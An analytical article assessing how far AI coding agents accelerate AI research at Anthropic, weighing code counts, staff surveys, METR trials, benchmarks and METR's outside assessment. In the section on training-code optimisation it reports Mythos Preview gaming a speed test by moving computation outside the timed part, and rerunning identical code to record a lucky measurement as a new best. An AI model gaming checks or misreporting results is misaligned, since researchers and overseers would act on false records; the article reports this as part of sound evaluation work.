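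Daily code output per Anthropic engineer then jumped to more than 45 times its 2024 level in the third quarter of 2026, TecStudio reports. Over roughly the same months, Claude's share of the code rose only from above 80% to above 90%. When an agent already writes nearly all the code, its share can barely rise, however much the volume grows. Anthropic again said the output figure measures volume, not an equivalent gain in engineering productivity.

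### How cheap code swells the count

Suppose that before coding agents, an engineer merged 1,000 lines of code in a 40-hour week. The engineer spent 20 hours writing the code and the other 20 deciding what to build, reading results and reviewing colleagues' work.

Now the engineer has an agent but still writes the hardest 800 lines by hand, which takes 16 hours, and spends the same 20 hours on everything else. That leaves four hours for directing the agent and checking what it produces. The agent writes the remaining 200 lines of the usual work, plus 7,000 lines that nobody would have written before, for a dashboard, extra tests and a clean-up of old code. The engineer merges 8,000 lines that week, eight times as many as before, and the agent wrote 90% of them.

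The agent took on 200 lines of the work that filled the old 40-hour week. Those lines accounted for four hours, so the agent's share was 10%. A more generous count also includes the extra 7,000 lines, which would have taken 140 hours by hand and which nobody would have paid a person to write. By that count, the agent's share was 144 of 180 hours, or 80%.

The value of the extra lines matters more than how long they would have taken to write. Kwa considers the possibility that barely useful code is worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. At 5%, the extra 7,000 lines are worth 350 ordinary ones, so increasing the week's code from 1,000 lines to 8,000 would raise its value by 35%.

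The example is probably more pessimistic than the actual situation at Anthropic, where some engineers no longer write any code by hand. Some of the extra code is also useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes improved the service, though nobody would have spent four years on them.

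Redwood Research argued that a 90% share of AI-written code would be less impressive than it sounds. AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code, which raises AI's share while adding little to output. Staff at an AI company also use their own product as much as they can, to test it and to learn what it is good for. Redwood guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

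A reader commented on Redwood Research's post that this estimate of the gain was too low if the 90% referred to merged code. The reader argued that developers at a good company are responsible for the code they submit, regardless of who or what wrote it, so the gain could be that small only if the quality of merged code had fallen a long way. The reader said a gain below fourfold would be surprising.

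The reply is a good answer to the suspicion that the extra code is junk, since review does stop a lot of code that doesn't work. But reviewers usually check whether a change is correct and readable, and seldom whether it was worth making, so the dashboard in the example would pass. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. Many of its staff believe that Claude's code was still somewhat worse than human code in late 2025, when Redwood and its reader were arguing, and had roughly caught up by May 2026. So quality had slipped a little at the time of the argument, though probably not by enough to settle it.

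### From lines to research output

Kwa has tried to work out how much research an eightfold rise in code could buy, and says that others at METR disagree with the answer. The simplest version of the model is

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before agents. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. Eight times the code then multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because the other half of the work has not grown, and each further line adds less.

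That formula assumes that code can replace other kinds of research work to some degree. Kwa varied this assumption widely, but the answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9 because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time on it, so agents must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, the agents' speed-up must have been smaller, but the extra code is worth more.

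They cancel only because the multiple is close to 8. Putting Anthropic's later figure of 45 into the same equations gives a range of 3.7 to 12, so the larger number is less informative about research than the smaller one. The low end would require agents to have made each hour of coding about 550 times as productive. It is more likely that a merged line in late 2026 no longer represents the same amount of useful work as a line in 2024.

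Even the estimate of 2.8 is based on counting old and new lines as equal. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for these extra lines with a middle value from that range reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4 times. If agents also speed up routine code more than critical code, Kwa's model then gives 1.8 to 2.1 times the research output. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 would put the true gain from coding agents at less than a third of the rise in lines.

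## Staff surveys and measured tests of speed

Kwa's estimate depends on assumptions about how much research a line of code is worth. A company can avoid those assumptions by asking its researchers how much more they get done with AI, or by timing people and agents at work. Staff can report on everything they do, including planning and reading results, but they may misjudge how much AI helps. Timed tests are more reliable but cover much less of that work.

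### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered a fixed set of answers on productivity, from "I get less done than before" up through bands of 20 percentage points to more than 100% more done in the same time. About 14% of respondents chose the top band, which did not separate people who had doubled their output from those who had quadrupled it.

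More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work, the lowest of five bands, which includes anyone who could delegate nothing. Anthropic notes that some people may have taken the phrase to mean handing over work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. The answers therefore don't measure how much work agents were doing under supervision, which was probably a good deal more.

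Respondents also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, which is about 16% of all their work. If their output had risen from 100 units to 150, roughly 24 of the extra 50 would have been work that would not have been done without Claude. Some of it may have mattered a great deal to the next model. The pre-training team mostly used Claude Code to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

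About half the respondents answered a post in the company's Slack channels. The rest were among 207 people the survey team messaged directly, 31% of whom replied. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The first question asked for the respondent's name, so employees were rating their employer's product without anonymity.

The better-known figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Limiting the question to such projects improved on the earlier survey because it should exclude dashboards that nobody would have built by hand. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, since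 many respondents may not have thought carefully about how the comparison was defined.

The models improved a lot in the seven months between the polls, but differences between the polls make the rise from 1.5 times to 4 times an unreliable measure of progress. The later poll covered only research teams, worded the question differently and had no top band.

Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, found the result hard to interpret. On one straightforward reading, AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as many hours without burning out. Anthropic does not believe its models are improving four times as fast. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a technical report that accompanied the model, it estimated that the gain in individual productivity less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because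 promising ideas still need computing power to be tested at scale. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40 times rather than four.

Others think a much smaller gain would be enough. Kwa cites a formula from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' output doubles the pace, and a fourfold gain multiplies it by about 2.1. Fitting a formula of the same form to Anthropic's statement gives an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain makes the pace only 1.3 times as fast. People who accept the fourfold figure can therefore still disagree widely about how much sooner the next model will arrive.

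### METR's objections

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to help decide whether a model was dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

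METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to choose the same answer. Even if every employee had chosen it, the risk could still have been anywhere between 0% and 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in a percentage.

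METR treated the small sample and the framing as lesser problems. The survey's title named the safety threshold at stake, and employees read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. This framing could have nudged employees to describe the model as less capable than they thought it was.

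Five of the 16 initially gave an answer above the lowest band. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the summary counted this missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use.

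Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed them with the respondents, as had happened before, but this time it left the answers unchanged.

Staff answering a safety survey are under pressure to make the model look weak, while employees rating their own productivity with the company's product may feel pressure to make it look strong. The same adjustment therefore would not correct both kinds of survey.

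METR has since tried to write better survey questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the frontier companies, and asked separately about speed and value (METR, 2026). To measure speed, it asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI. In one of the value questions, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median reported gain was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the value question.

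METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have been thinking of how long their current tasks would have taken by hand. The March poll's wording should have discouraged this, if respondents noticed it. If they did answer in terms of speed, and the same gap between speed and value applied to them, the fourfold gain would shrink to 1.9 to 2.7 times, which includes Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

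METR's survey has weaknesses, including a response rate of about 2% among people METR emailed. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR thinks the most likely reason is that they knew about an earlier experiment.

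### Believed speed and measured speed

That experiment used tools that are now long out of date. In the first half of 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). A random draw decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

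The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, the tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The misjudgement is more likely to have lasted, because it concerns people rather than tools. Developers who had just finished the work were wrong even about whether AI had helped. Anthropic responds that its staff have learned not to give AI the kinds of task that went badly in the trial, such as those that need a lot of unwritten knowledge about a large project. But the developers in the trial were also free to ignore the AI whenever it slowed them down, and they seem not to have noticed that it did.

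Random assignment isolates the effect of AI only on the tasks developers submit, and their choice of tasks was a problem from the start. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back important or daunting tasks because they feared having to do them without AI.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

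METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation. Participants who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

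METR believes that developers were faster with AI by early 2026, but its trial could not show by how much. It has considered assigning each developer to use AI for either all tasks or none. This would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would probably drive away even more of the heaviest AI users. Including such users in a trial would be even harder inside a frontier company, where some engineers have not written code by hand for months.

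### Estimating the time from finished code

Researchers can study finished work, which avoids asking anyone to give up AI. Epoch AI did this with the public repository for Codex, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models read each merged change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce exactly that change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the contributor-days spent on the change, where a contributor-day is one person's work on one day.

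| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unassisted work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column counts days on which a contributor's work would have taken more than 24 hours without help, so if the estimates are right, the contributor must have had help. Such days were rare until the end of 2025 and then became much more common. They were still a small minority in spring 2026, when the work done on about three-quarters of contributor-days would have taken less than 12 hours without help.

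Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours with an agent and merges a change that would have taken 30 hours by hand. AI has saved 22 hours if the engineer would otherwise have written the same change. But without an agent, the engineer might have settled for a simpler version that took ten hours, in which case AI has saved only two hours.

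The AI judges are another source of error. They largely agreed on which changes were bigger, but for the median change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The trend is therefore more reliable than the exact share of days above 24 hours. The trend could still be misleading if agents now write longer code for the same job and the judges treat length as difficulty, which Epoch AI told them not to do.

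The study covers real work that a company accepted into a product, which no trial with set tasks can do. However, the product is a harness, and the study does not cover the code that trains OpenAI's models because that code is not in a public repository.

### Making training code faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025. According to the Anthropic system card, Opus 4.5 reached a speed-up of 16.5 times, Opus 4.6 34 times, and Mythos Preview 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

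The test measures one skill, making a program run faster, and the models are now better at it than a person given a working day. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview is thirteen times better than a human engineer, because it gives no figure for what a person could do in a week. The model also wouldn't make a real training run 52 times faster. Anthropic points out that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and engineers have usually already tuned the code for an expensive run.

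A model can also cheat to reach a fixed target. Anthropic reports that in some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the score.

Mythos Preview did something similar in ordinary use. After a user asked it to optimise a program, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually fast result as a new best. A researcher who trusted that record would have wrongly concluded that the program had become faster.

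### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can judge where an investigation should go. It collected 129 moments from Claude Code sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, for example while debugging a training run that kept crashing. Each model received the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

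The researcher was already known to have chosen badly at these moments, so 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researcher. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won about 20% of those comparisons, it would beat researchers on more than half of all decisions only if they chose badly more than about 68% of the time.

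The comparison may be slightly unfair to the models, since a model that proposed the same strong step as the researcher presumably would not count as better. But it also favours them, because the researcher's step had been tried and its results recorded, while nobody tried the model's alternative to see whether it also led to a detour.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by running the experiments. The benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from them once given a problem. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, which is the same for every participant, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. This separates experimental judgement from programming skill.

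The eight tasks include choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning existing models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip designed for AI work, for up to 40 hours. A model's score is the computing time used by the best expert attempt divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model scores 2.

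Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably used computing time more efficiently than the best expert, though the margin is uncertain. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the benchmark does not measure how the model would compare with a researcher working with an agent, which is the usual arrangement at a frontier company.

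Since December 2025, the best models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing time used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Models are reaching expert-level results much sooner, but they are not improving beyond that level at the same rate. Reaching those results sooner is still valuable to a company whose researchers are waiting for chips.

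Separating the judgement from the coding does not seem to have distorted the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when Jaffe and Sherburn let it do both jobs in Claude Code, and 0.84 with a separate coder, so the results probably apply to ordinary coding agents too.

These results may apply less well to messier research. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so Claude Opus 5.0 had to guess what counted as success. Its score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this harder version, and they might also have scored lower on it.

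The models' ideas were competent but unoriginal. An AI classifier checked 540 of their final submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the published literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either. Of those, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new and get it to work.

The experts and the models differed more clearly in how they handled noise. The strongest experts first measured how much the result varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. This habit could lead a frontier company to include a useless change in a training run that costs millions of dollars.

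### From small experiments to a frontier run

None of these studies follows a frontier model through training. The tests that involve training use small models or a single chip, and scoring a *TasteVal* submission typically takes less than ten minutes. A pre-training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and a company can't repeat it with and without agents to compare speeds. The tests also don't cover choosing which problem to work on, combining different teams' proposed changes, or keeping a large cluster running. Survey respondents may have considered this work, but a single number for all their output can't show how much agents helped with each part.

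One experiment shows why small-scale results should be treated with caution. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

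## An outside assessment, and an estimate of the share of engineering

Tests on a single chip leave out most of what happens in a frontier training run, but the finished models reflect all of it. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to determine from Anthropic's finished models how fast they had been improving and how much of any change was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR held roughly fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees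 could start using them. These dates give a better timeline than product launches do, because a model may help to build its successor for weeks before its public release. METR worked only from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove any non-public information from the published text. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

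### About twice the earlier rate

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks of different difficulty into one number. Researchers can therefore use it to compare a 2024 model with a 2026 model, even though the tests that were hard for the first are far too easy for the second.

METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) reworks METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

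The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it comes from one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Adding other companies' models can change Anthropic's scores, because an index like this bases each benchmark's difficulty rating on the results of all the models. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. At 1.9 times the old rate, each year adds almost eleven months of extra progress, compared with less than five at 1.4 times.

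AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, since it covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. Epoch AI had expressed the same reservation about an earlier acceleration, which it linked to the reasoning models of 2024. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

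The unreleased models strengthen the case that the trend changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. That reading is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. In that case, part of the 1.9 comes from a one-off gain, which is weaker evidence about agents than a lasting change of pace would be.

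### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate rose to 1.9 times its old value, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

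Readers cannot check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR reports that the redactions cover a majority of the evidence it found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour.

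The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives the best rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts that began in 2024. The writer observes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast, but in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have helped much. The likely cause then was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Anthropic's models did not begin improving faster until late 2025, so the same method may have caused their speed-up a year later. If agents had caused it, OpenAI, which also uses them heavily, should have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up at each company.

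That is a serious objection, though OpenAI's second speed-up may not be visible yet. The total working time of its agents overtook that of its researchers only in the summer of 2026, and models built with that help would have reached the public late in the year, if at all. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't see that data, so they have to decide how much to trust METR's judgement.

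Agents worked with people on their share of the engineering, whatever the true percentage. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report, published in August, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

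METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was true, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was well short of doubling, and nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03.

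The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Cotra interprets the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

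In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say it had already observed a doubling, so the disagreement about August remains.

### From faster coding to faster research

METR measured the pace of progress directly. Another approach is to start from how much agents speed up coding and calculate what that should do for the rest of the work. The simplest tool for this is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work on adding processors to a machine inspired:

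S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, s is the speed-up of that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast, so p = 0.5 and s = 8. A project that took 40 hours now takes 20 hours of other work and 2.5 hours of coding, so S is about 1.8. If coding took no time, S would be 2.

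The 8 in this example is the value of s, which measures how much faster people can produce code, whereas Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is an increase in the amount they produced. Under the assumptions of Amdahl's law, every project needs the same mix of work as before, so a researcher who completes 1.8 times as many projects produces 1.8 times as much code. Kwa points out that if other work strictly limits how much code is useful, no speed-up in coding could lead to eight times as much code. So either researchers can partly replace other kinds of work with code, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

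Replacement is easy to imagine. A researcher who once thought for a day about which of five data mixtures to try can now have an agent write the code to test all five. Economists describe how readily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Kwa's model, when coding was originally half of the work, the researcher's gain is

S = (0.5 × s^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

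If σ is zero, meaning that no replacement is possible, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it approaches the square root of s, which is how Kwa got 2.8. The amount of code rises by s^σ × S^(1−σ). The table shows the calculation for both ways of using the number 8.

| How far code can replace other work (σ) | Research output if coding is 8 times as fast | Research output if people produce 8 times as much code |
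|---|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 1.78 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 |

Kwa prefers to start from how much code people write, because that gives a narrower range of estimates than how fast they can code.

The rows also imply different divisions of researchers' time. If σ is 0.5, an hour of coding must have become 23 times as productive, and researchers now spend only 17% of their time coding. If σ is 2, an hour of coding has become less than five times as productive, and coding takes up 83% of their time. Anthropic could rule out some of these possibilities by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

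All of this takes the eightfold figure at face value. Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, objects that agents may use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and that perhaps half of the code has very little value. Eight times as much code would then be only about 2.7 times as much real code. With σ at 1, that implies a 1.6-fold gain in research output. Rush also doubts that any single metric can show what is going on at this stage, which is a fair criticism because the argument relies heavily on one count.

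### Why chips limit the gain

Speeding up researchers' work does not speed up model progress by the same amount, because researchers still have to test their ideas on chips. Suppose a team spends four days preparing an experiment and then waits four days for the result. Agents that cut the preparation to half a day shorten the cycle from eight days to four and a half. A team that already prepared each experiment while the previous one was running gains no extra experiments, because its chips were never idle. It can still benefit by choosing better experiments or writing code that needs less computing power, but those gains are harder to achieve than faster coding.

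Cotra uses the same reasoning in reverse to ask how much faster researchers must have become if progress doubled. The first step is to estimate how much faster methods must have improved, since part of progress comes from training models with more computing power. Suppose methods and computing power each accounted for half of the earlier rate. If training compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods accounted for two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

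If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and computing power stays on its old path, labour has to grow by the square of the gain in methods, which is a factor of four to nine. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need an ever larger boost just to keep up the new pace, and settles on a factor of about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. This figure is demanding because it means every researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading and coding in one day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

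Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, close to Cotra's figure. The agreement may be a coincidence, since people have judged their own speed-ups badly in the past.

Computing power for experiments may also have grown faster than it used to. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips. Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power is fixed, but only twice as much if computing power for experiments also doubles. Allowing for growth in that computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared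 with METR's 80%.

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, and growth at a constant rate would not explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's argument holds only if the part spent on experiments has grown faster than before. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have provided some evidence on this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

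The two percentages also measure slightly different things. If Anthropic bought more chips because agents had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the gain from the chips too. But Tadepalli's division is more useful to a company deciding whether to rent an agent, because renting one would not give the company the extra chips.

### An estimate of the share of engineering

None of these figures measures the share of engineering, meaning the fraction of the work that agents do, with each task weighted by the time a person would have needed. METR published nothing on individual stages of training. Anthropic's automation index comes closest, but its levels are not shares. AL3, described as "large chunks of the work", could mean that agents do a third of a task or three-quarters of it.

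This illustrative estimate assumes that, without agents, people would divide their hours among Epoch AI's six phases as in the second column below. Building gets the largest share because the researchers Epoch AI interviewed described implementation as slow. Including the code that people write while running and analysing experiments, coding takes roughly half of the total hours, as in Kwa's model.

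| Phase | Share of hours | At AL4 | At AL3 | At AL2 or below | Done by agents, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 10% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 29% |
| Design | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 54% |
| Build | 35% | 35% | 65% | 0% | 62% |
| Run | 20% | 45% | 55% | 0% | 66% |
| Analyse | 15% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 57% |
| Communicate | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 51% |
| All work | 100% | 26% | 66% | 8% | 57% |

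Only the totals for the automation levels come from a source, Anthropic's report that about 26% of its work was at AL4, more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. The division among phases is a guess guided by OpenAI's usage records, in which agents do a lot of building and monitoring but very little high-level planning.

The last column also depends on how much of a task agents are assumed to do at each level. The middle case assumes 85% at AL4, 50% at AL3 and 20% at AL2 or below. In the building phase, 35% of the work is at AL4 and 65% is at AL3, so agents do about 62% of it. Averaging all the phases, weighted by their hours, gives 57%.

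The low and high cases change every assumption in the same direction. The low case also assumes that Claude, which graded its own contribution for the index, rated a quarter of the AL3 and AL4 work one level too high.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' part of AL4 work | 70% | 85% | 95% | 53% to 59% |
| Agents' part of AL3 work | 30% | 50% | 70% | 44% to 70% |
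| Agents' part of work at AL2 or below | 10% | 20% | 30% | 56% to 58% |
| Hours in the six phases, in the order above (%) | 15, 15, 25, 15, 15, 15 | 10, 10, 35, 20, 15, 10 | 5, 5, 45, 25, 15, 5 | 54% to 60% |
| AL3 and AL4 work graded a level too high | 25% | None | None | 50% to 57% |
| Share of engineering | 31% | 57% | 76% | |

The agents' share of AL3 work affects the estimate most, moving it by 26 percentage points, because about two-thirds of all the work is at that level. The division of researchers' time between coding and meetings matters less. A company could improve the estimate considerably by recording how long people spend directing and correcting the agent on a few hundred AL3 tasks, then having experienced engineers estimate how long each task would have taken by hand.

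If Anthropic weighted the index's tasks by the hours its staff spend on them now, work that agents have largely taken over counts for too little, and the true share is higher than the table suggests. On the other hand, the index may miss human work that left no written record, which would make the true share lower.

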